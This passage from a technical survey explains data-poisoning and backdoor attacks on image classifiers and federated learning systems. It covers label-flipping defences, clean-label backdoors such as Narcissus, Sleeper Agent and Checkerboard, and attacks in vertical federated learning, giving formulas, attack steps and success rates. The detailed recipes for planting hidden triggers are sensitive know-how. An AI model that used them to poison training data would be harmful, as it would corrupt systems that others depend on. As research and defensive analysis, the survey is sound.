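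The server must know the share of malicious clients in advance to decide how many clients to keep. It also needs labelled data, which makes the problem partly easier because the server can test a model trained on a client's labels even though it still can't check the labels themselves.

FLTrust also relies on a clean dataset, but uses it to train a reference update. The server gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to it. The evidence for this defence is mixed. In *Federated Art Chase*, 1,000 clean images were enough to cut the three malicious clients' success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%. But in the heavily biased MNIST test, accuracy on fives under FLTrust was 0%.

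### Letting clients report their accuracy

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) moved the check to the clients, which hold the labels. Before local training, each client measures the shared model's accuracy on its own labelled data and reports the result to the server. If honest clients have shaped the model, its accuracy should be lower on data with flipped labels than on honestly labelled data.

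The server compares each report with the average and changes the client's trust score by

$$\pm\, 0.1 \times (\text{average accuracy} - \text{client's accuracy})^2$$

with a plus sign for clients above the average and a minus sign for those below it. It rescales the scores so that they add up to one and uses them as weights when it combines the models. From the third round, it counts how often a client's score is below 0.0005, and it excludes the client after six such rounds.

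Suppose that every client starts with a score of 0.01, and that 60 honest clients each report 95% while 40 malicious ones each report 5%. The average is 59%, so each malicious client is 54 points below it and loses about 0.029 from its score. A single round therefore reduces the malicious scores to zero.

Rahman and colleagues tested 100 clients on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, with 40% malicious in each case. AntiFLipper identified every malicious client without excluding an honest one. This took at most 11 rounds on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows overall CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over all 100 rounds:

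| Method | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 47.21% | 50.95% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 63.90% | 60.93% |
| MultiKrum | 32.86% | 44.08% |
| Principal component analysis | 70.28% | 53.58% |
| Clustering of output gradients | 69.96% | 64.58% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.09% | 68.23% |

The attack in this comparison favoured AntiFLipper. Malicious clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs, so the shared model's predictions failed to match almost all the labels in their datasets. The two methods based on output gradients were designed to find one source class and one target class. If an attacker with IID data relabelled only one class in ten, the accuracy gap would shrink to about a tenth and the trust penalty to about a hundredth. Rahman and colleagues did not test such an attack, but they acknowledge that partial flipping might keep a client close to the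 average.

AntiFLipper also depends on a protected routine on the client's device to measure and report accuracy truthfully. A malicious client that could replace its reported accuracy with a number near the average would avoid the penalty, and the server could not detect the change. Rahman and colleagues suggest running the routine in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, but they did not build or test this. They assume that the attacker can falsify labels but cannot tamper with the training code, the update or the report, which is a stronger assumption than most work on malicious clients makes.

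Clients need little extra computation, an estimated 11% to check all their local data and about 1% to check a tenth of it. However, the reports reveal something about each client's data, especially if the dataset is small. The non-IID tests also covered only moderate differences between clients. An honest client whose data differ strongly from everyone else's could report low accuracy round after round, and the server would eventually exclude it.

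## How can a model learn a backdoor from correctly labelled samples?

A model can ignore a pattern in the corner of a bird photo labelled "bird", because the bird already predicts the label. If the photo shows an aeroplane but is still labelled "bird", only the pattern predicts the label.

The gradient for the output layer, $(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y])\,h$, illustrates the difference. The feature vector $h$ now includes whatever the network extracts from the pattern. Suppose the model assigns "bird" a probability of 0.99 for an image of a bird and 0.01 for an image of an aeroplane. If both images carry the pattern and the label "bird", the factor $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$ in the bird row is −0.01 for the bird and −0.99 for the aeroplane. If the pattern also contributes equally to both feature vectors, one training step on the aeroplane strengthens the link between the pattern and "bird" 99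 times as much as one step on the bird.

Turner and colleagues tested the simplest clean-label backdoor in centralised training, where one party trains the model on the whole dataset and an attacker supplies a small part of it. Ranking training images by their loss had exposed some of the mislabelled samples in Gu and colleagues' attack, so Turner and colleagues kept that attack's corner pattern but added it only to images from the target class. Even with the pattern on a quarter of the target class's CIFAR-10 training images (1,250 of 5,000), attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, about 75 poisoned images were enough for a very effective attack.

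In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap when they poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images. Gu and colleagues' patch had an attack success rate of 88.12% with wrong labels and 2.60% with correct ones. The simple clean-label version worked only when a very large share of the target class was poisoned, such as 70%.

### Making the samples hard to classify

To fix this, Turner and colleagues distorted the poisoned images before adding the trigger. If the bird is hard for the model to recognise, the loss on that image is high, and learning to rely on the trigger is an easy way to reduce it. They tried two kinds of distortion.

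The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers, called latent vectors, into realistic images. Let $G$ be the generator, $x_1$ a bird photo and $x_2$ a photo from another class. The attacker first finds the latent vectors that best reproduce the two photos:

$$z_i = \arg\min_z \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

They then generate an image part of the way from the first to the second:

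$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the result is approximately the original bird, and at $\tau = 1$ it is approximately the other photo. Turner and colleagues used $\tau = 0.2$. (Their printed formula has the two weights the other way round, but their example images fit this order.)

The second method is adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. Attackers normally use such changes to fool a finished model. Here they put them in the training data. Given a separate model with parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for the image that this model finds hardest within a fixed distance of the original:

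$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

The search takes 100 steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then brings the image back within the limit if it has moved too far from the original. The attacker doesn't need the victim's model, because perturbations that fool one model often fool others.

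Turner and colleagues perturbed images at $\varepsilon = 300$, the setting at which the labels still looked right to them. Poisoning 75 images, or 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set, gave more than 50% attack success for half of the ten classes. The attack had no apparent effect on test accuracy, which was 87%, except when they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified target-class images that lacked it.

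Adversarial perturbation worked better than interpolation, although both make images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because interpolated images are blurry and have few strong features of any class. Even a weak association with the trigger is enough to classify them during training, but it fails at test time on a sharp photo of an aeroplane. Perturbed images contain features of other classes, so the model has to learn to predict "bird" from the trigger despite those features. To check this explanation, they added random noise to the images. A little noise typically made the attack more effective, but heavy noise, which destroys the original features, made it ineffective.

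The training loss gives more direct evidence that the model relies on the trigger. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 car images and measured the loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but it stayed high when the trigger was removed, even though the model classified ordinary test images well. The two sets of images differed only in the trigger, so the model must have used it to classify the poisoned samples.

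### Faint triggers and data augmentation

A black-and-white pattern in the corner of a photo looks odd even if the label is correct, so Turner and colleagues made a fainter version. They brightened the pixels under the pattern's white squares and darkened those under its black ones, by as little as 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, instead of replacing them. When they tested this version on the dog class, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for the attack to work, but 300 were.

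Data augmentation caused another problem. Many training programs randomly flip and crop images to give the model more varied examples. This made a trigger in a single corner almost useless, since a crop can cut it off. Turner and colleagues copied the pattern into all four corners, so that some of it survives any flip or crop. Augmentation then increased the attack's success. The researchers conjecture that augmentation makes classification harder, so the model relies more on the trigger.

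The attack needed at least 300 images, or 6% of one class and 0.6% of the training set, with faint triggers in all four corners and data augmentation. An attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and a stronger one at test time. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength trigger succeeded on almost all of them.

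Turner and colleagues' attack did much worse in a stricter test in *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021). They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images but limited the distortion and the trigger together to a change of 16 per pixel value. The attack then succeeded on only 3.66% of triggered images, averaged over three network architectures. Hard samples alone are evidently not enough when the training images must look almost unaltered.

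### Feature collision

Other attacks alter an image so that its internal representation matches that of a different image. Shafahi and colleagues used this method to make a model misclassify one unaltered target photo, so their attack isn't a backdoor. When they retrained only the final layer, the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, which put the poisoned image on the side of its label. The target photo ended up on that side too because its representation was almost the same.

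When all the layers were trained, the decision boundary hardly moved. The early layers changed until the network represented the poisoned image like other images of its class, while its representation of the target photo stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by overlaying a faint copy of the target photo on about 50 different images. The network could not separate all of them from the target, so it misclassified the target as their class.

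Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a true backdoor. They start with an aeroplane photo $s$ and paste a small coloured patch on it to get $\tilde{s}$. They then alter a bird photo $b$ until the network represents it like the aeroplane with the patch:

$$\arg\min_x \|f(x) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - b\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

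As in Shafahi and colleagues' formula, $f$ is the network's internal representation. The constraint keeps the change to every pixel value below $\varepsilon$, here 16. The training set then contains a bird labelled "bird" with no visible patch, and the attacker reveals the patch only at test time. To make the attack work on other aeroplane photos, the attacker prepares many poisoned images together. At every step, the attacker draws new aeroplane photos, pastes the patch at random positions and matches each poisoned image with a patched photo that is close to it in the network's representation.

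They tested ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photos, and added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the target class. The victim took a pretrained network and retrained its final layer to tell the two classes apart. Accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, but accuracy on source-class images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. Gu and colleagues' dirty-label attack lowered it to 42.4% with the same number of poisoned images, so keeping the labels correct made the attack only slightly less effective in this setting.

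However, the setting strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the pretrained network, and the victim left most of that network unchanged. In a variant of the experiment, the attack was weaker when the victim retrained more layers. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer and 64.6% when it retrained all three fully connected layers. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of patched images from a single source class but on only 30.7% of those from all the others.

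*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable on white-box models, whose parameters the attacker knows. The attacker loses this knowledge when the victim trains a new network from scratch. In that setting, Souri and colleagues measured an average success rate of 4.09% for the hidden-trigger attack.

### Gradient matching

Gradient matching is designed for networks trained from scratch. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss that the attacker would like to reduce, for example the loss from labelling aeroplanes with a patch as birds. Putting such aeroplanes in the training set would require wrong labels. But training moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ against the gradient of the training loss, and the approximate effect of that step on the attacker's loss is

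$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the attacker's loss falls. A model that trains on the poisoned birds then also learns to classify aeroplanes with the patch as birds, although it never sees one. The attacker therefore adjusts the birds' pixels to minimise

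$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the average gradient on the poisoned images. The result is 0 if the gradients have the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used this principle to make networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset misclassify a chosen test image. The test image is unmodified, so this is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Souri and colleagues note that such attacks often fail with more than one target image.

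Their own attack, Sleeper Agent, is a backdoor because it matches the gradient for source-class images that carry a patch. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, on clean data.
2. They choose the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most.
3. They adjust the pixels of those images by at most 16 to align the gradients.
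4. They retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times along the way, because a perturbation that suits a clean model may not suit one that is learning from poisoned images.

The CIFAR-10 results depend strongly on the number of poisoned images. Success here is the share of patched images from one source class that the model assigns to the target class:

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Attack success |
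|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.27% |

Even with 500 poisoned images, accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.15 percentage points. With 500 randomly chosen images and no retraining of the surrogate, the attack succeeded 33.95% of the time. Choosing images by gradient raised this to 63.49%. Images that are difficult for the model tend to have large gradients, so this selection probably works for the same reason as Turner and colleagues' distortions, but uses images that are already difficult. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that most existing backdoor attacks still choose samples at random, and combines sample selection with trigger design.

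The poisoned images don't have to come from the target class. When Souri and colleagues poisoned correctly labelled images from all ten classes, the attack success rate was 41.90% with 1% of the training set poisoned and 66.51% with 3%.

The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. When the poisoned images were made with a single surrogate network and the victim used a different architecture, the attack succeeded on about 30% of patched images. Using several surrogate architectures, none of them the victim's, raised the average to 53.60%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images gave 44% success with a surrogate that had the victim's architecture. Success also varied widely between pairs of classes, from very low to almost complete.

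### Triggers with target-class features

The triggers in the attacks above are arbitrary. A coloured patch has no connection with birds until the model learns one. Zeng and colleagues instead optimise the trigger itself. In their attack, Narcissus, the trigger $\delta$ is the pattern that makes a surrogate model most confident about images of the target class $t$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

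Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, and $\Delta$ limits the change in each pixel value to 16. Turner and colleagues' perturbation instead maximises the loss on each target-class image. This weakens the features that compete with the trigger, whereas Narcissus makes the trigger resemble a strong feature of the class.

The attacker builds the surrogate by training a model on similar public images and then briefly fine-tuning it on target-class images. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Zeng and colleagues used public images from Tiny-ImageNet that shared no classes with CIFAR-10. They optimised one pattern for all the target-class images, added it to a few of them, and tripled its strength at test time.

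They compared the attack with Turner and colleagues' method and with Gu and colleagues' dirty-label patch, using the same number of poisoned images for each:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Turner and colleagues' method | Dirty-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 97.36% | 3.21% | 88.12% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | 99.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 85.81% | 1.72% | 0.39% |

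On all three datasets, a clean-label backdoor was more successful than this dirty-label one. The dirty-label attack used an arbitrary patch, so the comparison shows that the choice of trigger can matter more than the labels, not that correct labels help the model learn a backdoor. An attacker willing to change labels could use an optimised trigger too. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones, which fits the comparisons in which only the labels change.

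In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a pattern made from bird features had an attack success rate of only 0.44% on an unpoisoned model. This indicates that the attack worked because of the 25 poisoned training images, rather than because bird features can fool a model that has no backdoor.

They also recommend measuring accuracy on clean target-class images separately. A clean-label backdoor puts all its poisoned samples into one class, so a high poisoning rate can damage that class while overall accuracy hardly changes. With Narcissus and 25 poisoned images, accuracy on clean birds was 94.10%, compared with 93.60% for the unpoisoned model.

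### How few images are enough?

More recent work reduces both the number of poisoned images and the computation needed. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed pattern that brightens and darkens alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern. It needs no surrogate model, and preparing the poisoned images takes less than 0.1 seconds. Most of the optimised attacks in the paper's comparison took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

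They derived the pattern by asking which fixed change would stand out most from the natural variation between images. If images have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$, their measure of separation is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

Brightening a whole photo scores low because photos naturally differ in brightness. A change in a direction in which photos rarely vary scores high. The attacker has no data from which to estimate $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. With a pattern value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel, the problem becomes to maximise

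$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive. Each squared difference is at most 4, which it reaches when one neighbour is 1 and the other is −1. A chessboard does this for every pair of horizontal and vertical neighbours at once, so no pattern can score higher. Only the same chessboard with its signs reversed scores equally high.

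The CIFAR-10 results of the four approaches show how far the required number of images has fallen, but their conditions differ:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Share of training set | Strength of trigger at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% | fully visible pattern | over 50% for half the classes |
| Souri and colleagues | 500 | 10% | 1% | visible patch | 85.27%, one source class |
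| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 0.5% | 0.05% | up to 48 per pixel value | 97.36% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | up to 10 per pixel value | 95.72% |

Yang and colleagues reached 74.41% with a single poisoned image. Unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.20% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the poisoned model had learned nearly all of this response from the poisoned data.

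This result complicates Turner and colleagues' explanation, because the model learns the pattern even though a bird with a faint checkerboard over it is not obviously hard to classify. Making samples difficult is therefore one way to plant a clean-label backdoor, but it doesn't seem to be necessary if the trigger is distinctive enough. Yang and colleagues' formula explains why the pattern stands out, but they show only by experiment that a network learns to associate it with the label.

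The attack needed more poisoned images on other datasets and networks. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 83.76% success with 520 poisoned images and 59.23% with 460. The 520 images made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. A clean-label attacker who poisons only target-class images can run out of them, so the size of the target class can limit the attack more than the size of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave only 50.23% and 35.77% success against two transformer networks, which usually need more training data than the convolutional networks in the main tests.

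Yang and colleagues also tested Narcissus, and it succeeded on 0.53% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 97.36% Zeng and colleagues had reported. The new test used 20 images instead of 25, limited the training trigger to 10 per pixel value instead of 16, and didn't strengthen the trigger at test time. Strengthening it by half raised success only to 0.97%. The comparison therefore shows how Narcissus performs under a tighter limit, but is little evidence of which attack is better under the conditions for which Zeng and colleagues designed theirs.

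Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, had already found that backdoor and poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup and may not generalise to realistic conditions. The 0.04% figure applies to a particular pattern, dataset and network, so a defender cannot treat it as a general minimum or assume that a training set with a higher proportion of poisoned images is compromised.

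### What the attacker has to know

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know about the victim's data and model. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. The true backdoors require the following:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Inputs the trigger affects |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Data from the same distribution and knowledge of the architecture; less accurate knowledge gives a weaker attack | All other classes |
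| Saha and colleagues | The victim's pretrained network and images from the source and target classes | Mainly one source class |
| Souri and colleagues | Training data from all classes to build surrogates, but not the victim's architecture | One source class |
| Zeng and colleagues | Target-class images, public images of a similar kind and the general purpose of the model | All other classes |
| Yang and colleagues | Target-class images and the knowledge that the model classifies natural images | All other classes |

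Turner and colleagues tested the weaker attacker by computing perturbations with a different architecture and images from another dataset with the same classes. The attack became less effective but still clearly outperformed the simple baseline. Zeng and colleagues went further by building a surrogate from public images alone, without fine-tuning it on the target class, and their trigger still reached 85.88% success on CIFAR-10.

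Attacks that need only target-class images suit someone who contributes to a dataset without seeing the rest of it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained on photos from many users, each of whom can alter only their own photos. A federated client has similarly limited access to data, but it receives the current shared model in every round it joins. It can therefore compute gradients on the real model, while a centralised attacker would need a surrogate.

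## Why would a federated attacker keep the labels correct?

A malicious client in ordinary federated learning has little reason to keep the labels correct. Goldblum and colleagues point out that federated attacks need not be clean-label, because the victim cannot see the attacker's training data. The client can give its samples any label, or leave the data alone and alter its update directly. Turner and colleagues found that correct labels also make a backdoor harder to plant when the trigger is an arbitrary pattern.

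This objection assumes that the attacker runs the client. Goldblum and colleagues give two general reasons for using a clean-label backdoor. The attacker may have no access to the labelling process, or someone may inspect the samples and notice wrong labels. Either can apply in federated learning, depending on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Who sets the labels | Correct labels are |
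|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its samples, labels and update | The attacker | Optional |
| Outsider who supplies data to an honest client | Some inputs | The client or its annotators | Forced |
| Insider at a client that audits its data | Some inputs and labels | The attacker, subject to inspection | Useful |
| Party in vertical federated learning that holds only features | Its own features of every sample | Another party | Forced |
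| Malicious client in self-supervised training | Its samples and local training | Nobody during training | Not applicable |

A malicious client might keep its labels correct, hoping to make its update less conspicuous, since correctly labelled samples do not reverse the signs in the output layer as flipped ones do.

### Outside data and internal audits

An honest client may train on data from strangers. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who put corrupted data on the web and wait for automated programs to collect it. If the client's own staff or trusted software then labels the data, the attacker controls only the inputs and has to use clean-label poisoning, unless they can trick the labelling process.

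Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate email. The messages enter the training set with the correct label, "spam", and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. It then gives legitimate email a higher spam score. The attacker doesn't have to change any labels, although the attack is not a backdoor because it affects ordinary messages. In a federated spam filter, honest clients would pass on the attacker's data by reporting these messages.

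An outsider who poisons an honest client's data is weaker than a malicious client. The honest client trains as prescribed, so the outsider cannot enlarge the client's update or choose when the client takes part. The outsider also does not receive the shared model each round, and their data make up a small part of the total. If they supply 5% of one client's samples and ten clients of equal size take part, they have poisoned 0.5% of the data used in that round.

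An attacker might also keep the labels correct to pass an audit. Suppose several hospitals train a shared model and an employee at one of them can edit its records. The server cannot open those records, but the hospital's reviewers can. They might notice a scan with the wrong diagnosis, but a faintly altered scan with the right diagnosis would pass a check of its label. Label flipping has the advantage, as Goldblum and colleagues note, of leaving no strange artefacts in the inputs, so an audit that only looks for damaged images would be more likely to catch the clean-label attack.

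An internal audit is useful only if the organisation is honest. A malicious organisation could show its auditors one dataset and train on another.

### How vertical federated learning divides features and labels

In vertical federated learning, an attacker who holds only features cannot change the labels at all. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurance company that wants to predict risk. The insurer holds the labels, a maker of wearable devices holds activity data, and a healthcare centre holds medical data on the same people. Once they have matched their records, they train as follows:

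1. The insurer selects a batch of people and sends their record numbers to the other parties.
2. Each party runs its own features through a network called a bottom model and sends the insurer the output, a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The insurer joins the embeddings together and feeds them into a top model, which predicts each person's risk.
4. The insurer compares the predictions with the labels, updates the top model and sends each party the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding.
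5. Each party uses this gradient to update its bottom model.

Unlike the server in horizontal federated learning, the insurer does not average model updates. All parties take part in every prediction after training. A malicious device maker can therefore add a trigger directly to the embedding it sends, during training and afterwards.

The attack is "clean-label" here only in the narrower sense that the attacker cannot access the labels and so leaves them unchanged. Turner and colleagues' test is whether a sample looks correctly labelled to a person. That test is hard to apply because the insurer sees only a label and embeddings that a person cannot interpret.

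### Why the attacker must first find the target class

To link a trigger to a class, the attacker has to add it to samples with that label. If they added it to random samples from ten equally common classes, only a tenth would have the target label, and the model would not learn to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker therefore needs to work out which samples belong to the target class.

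The gradients provide a clue. Suppose that the top model is a single softmax layer, and that $w_k^{(i)}$ contains the weights connecting party $i$'s embedding $E_i$ to the score for class $k$. The party then receives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i} = \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y])\, w_k^{(i)}$$

At the start of training with ten classes, every $p_k$ is about 0.1. The factor in brackets is about −0.9 for the true class and +0.1 for each of the others, so all samples with the same label produce nearly the same gradient. As the model improves, the factors shrink towards zero and the groups become harder to separate.

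Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change in their experiments, where gradients were informative only early in training. Embeddings revealed the classes only after the bottom model had learned to extract useful features. Even if the attacker can separate the samples into groups, they need at least one known example to tell which group is the target class.

### BadVFL

Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), in *BadVFL*, combined label inference with a clean-label backdoor. (Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, gave a different attack the same name.) The attack has three stages:

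1. The malicious party trains normally at first. It then runs a small set of labelled examples through its bottom model, trains a classifier on the embeddings and uses it to estimate the labels of the training samples.
2. It chooses a source class and a target class and adds a small trigger to copies of source-class images, in the area where a change affects the classifier's loss most.
3. It alters some target-class images so that their embeddings resemble those of the source-class images with the trigger, and continues training.

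The last stage is a form of feature collision, like Saha and colleagues' attack. (The paper's formula applies the perturbation to source-class images, but its explanation and summary describe altering target-class images.)

In the main experiments, two parties each held half of every image, or half of the numerical features in Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks. The attacker had 40 labelled examples for CIFAR-10 and for CINIC-10, a larger dataset that also has ten classes. They had 400 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 100 for Criteo. The poisoning rate is the share of target-class samples the attacker altered:

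| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 10% poisoning | Attack success at 1% poisoning | Attack success at 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 77% | 61% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 70% | 47% | 78% |
| CINIC-10 | 73% | 69% | 55% | 74% |
| Criteo | 71% | 67% | 58% | 79% |

The Criteo result is hard to interpret. The dataset has only two classes, and the unpoisoned model already misclassified 29% of ordinary samples. The trigger replaced half of the attacker's numerical features with a value outside their usual range, which could cause errors even without a backdoor. Naseri and colleagues do not report how often the trigger caused an unpoisoned model to misclassify samples.

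The CIFAR-10 attack's success depended heavily on when the attacker started poisoning. In training that lasted 100 rounds, the attack succeeded on 35% of triggered images if poisoning started after round 10, 85% after round 60 and 37% after round 90. The attacker's label estimates were still poor early in training, and a late start left too few rounds to plant the backdoor. The attacker needs to identify only the source and target classes, so the success rate was still 84% with labelled examples from only four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

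Similar classes were easier to attack. When the attacker chose the two classes with the closest embeddings, dogs and cats, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 85% to 89% at 10% poisoning and from 72% to 84% at 5%. With ten parties, one of them malicious, the success rate was 77% even though the attacker altered 20% of the target class.

Naseri and colleagues considered three countermeasures, including Neural Cleanse, a method for finding triggers in a trained model. They argue that it would not work because the server receives embeddings instead of images. Adding random noise to the embeddings was more promising. It cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 58% with a variance of 0.1 and to 42% with a variance of 1, and barely affected accuracy.

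Anomaly detection reduced attack success further, to 34%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. Because the server held the labels, it could look for unusual embeddings within each class and exclude the most anomalous samples from training. However, the researchers gave the server the share of poisoned samples, and the check required a lot of computation.

### Changing the prediction without a backdoor

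In vertical federated learning, a malicious party may not need to poison the training data, because it also supplies features for every prediction. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests two attacks that exploit this. In the replay attack, the party saves the embedding of a sample that the model confidently assigns to the target class, and later sends it in place of another sample's embedding. In the generation attack, it uses repeated queries to construct an embedding that pushes predictions towards the target class.

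The experiments used eight public datasets, including data on company bankruptcies, advertising clicks, film reviews, handwritten digits and Android apps. Without any poisoning, the generation attack succeeded almost 99% of the time on the bankruptcy, advertising and film data if the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than half of the features for considerable success.

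Qiu and colleagues then introduced a poisoning stage, in which the attacker added the same random noise to the embeddings of 1% of the target-class samples. This is close to a simple clean-label backdoor with the noise as the trigger. The noise mostly failed on its own. When the attacker held 30% of the features, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was nearly 0%, and it only just exceeded 10% even when the attacker poisoned 9% of the target class. On the advertising and film data, however, the noise alone had a high success rate if the attacker held more than half of the features.

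Poisoning was more useful when combined with the other attacks. With half of the CIFAR-10 features, it raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90% and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. Success again depended on the choice of classes. With 30% of the features, the generation attack caused horses to be classified as deer in 87.23% of cases but as cars in only 0.01%.

The attacker needs some information about the labels or predictions. Qiu and colleagues assume that the attacker either sees the model's class probabilities or knows the labels of about 1% of the samples. With only the labels, the generation attack was weaker but still effective if the attacker held more than half of the features, or 30% in the two-class tasks.

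Normalising the embeddings, one of two defences tested, limits how strong a signal one party can send. It reduced the generation attack's success rate on MNIST from 85% to 0% when the attacker held 30% of the features, but had little effect when the attacker held more than half. The other defence, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the top model. It barely affected the attacks on the bankruptcy and advertising data. It almost stopped the generation attack on images, but main-task accuracy also fell rapidly as the dropout rate increased.

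### Later tests on more realistic data

Zhao and colleagues retested nine attacks on vertical federated learning under common training settings. Most earlier experiments had split ordinary images between parties, so they added five datasets whose features divide more naturally. Their measure of attack success differs from the usual one because it includes inputs that already belong to the target class. A trigger that did nothing would therefore still get a score. Since the model assigns each input to exactly one class, that score is one divided by the number of classes when averaged over every possible target:

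| Dataset | Classes | Score if the trigger does nothing | Naseri and colleagues' attack | Qiu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 15.49% | 64.12% |
| Satellite | 4 | 25.0% | 7.92% | 38.93% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 5.6% | 5.31% | 7.82% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20.0% | 20.38% | 28.75% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33.3% | 36.64% | 89.56% |
| NUS-WIDE | 2 | 50.0% | 49.86% | 96.30% |

Naseri and colleagues' attack had little or no effect in most of these tests, despite its 85% success rate in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Part of the difference may be due to how success was measured, since the original attack targeted one source class and the new score averages over all of them. Zhao and colleagues also used the same optimiser and learning rate throughout and did not tune the attacks for each new dataset. Their results show that the original figure does not generalise well, though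 they do not rule out a high success rate for a carefully chosen pair of classes.

Vertical backdoors can still succeed when the attacker has good label information. Another attack in the benchmark, BackSplitVFL, scored between 72% and 100% on all six datasets, but it requires several samples the attacker already knows belong to the target class. Effective attacks were also easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues measured how well embedding size separated malicious samples from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score was close to 1 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with success rates below 20%.

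None of the eight defences tested worked consistently. Normalising the embeddings reduced average attack success on NUS-WIDE from 82.80% to 54.02%, close to the 50% expected from a trigger with no effect, but success on Vehicle stayed at about 74%.

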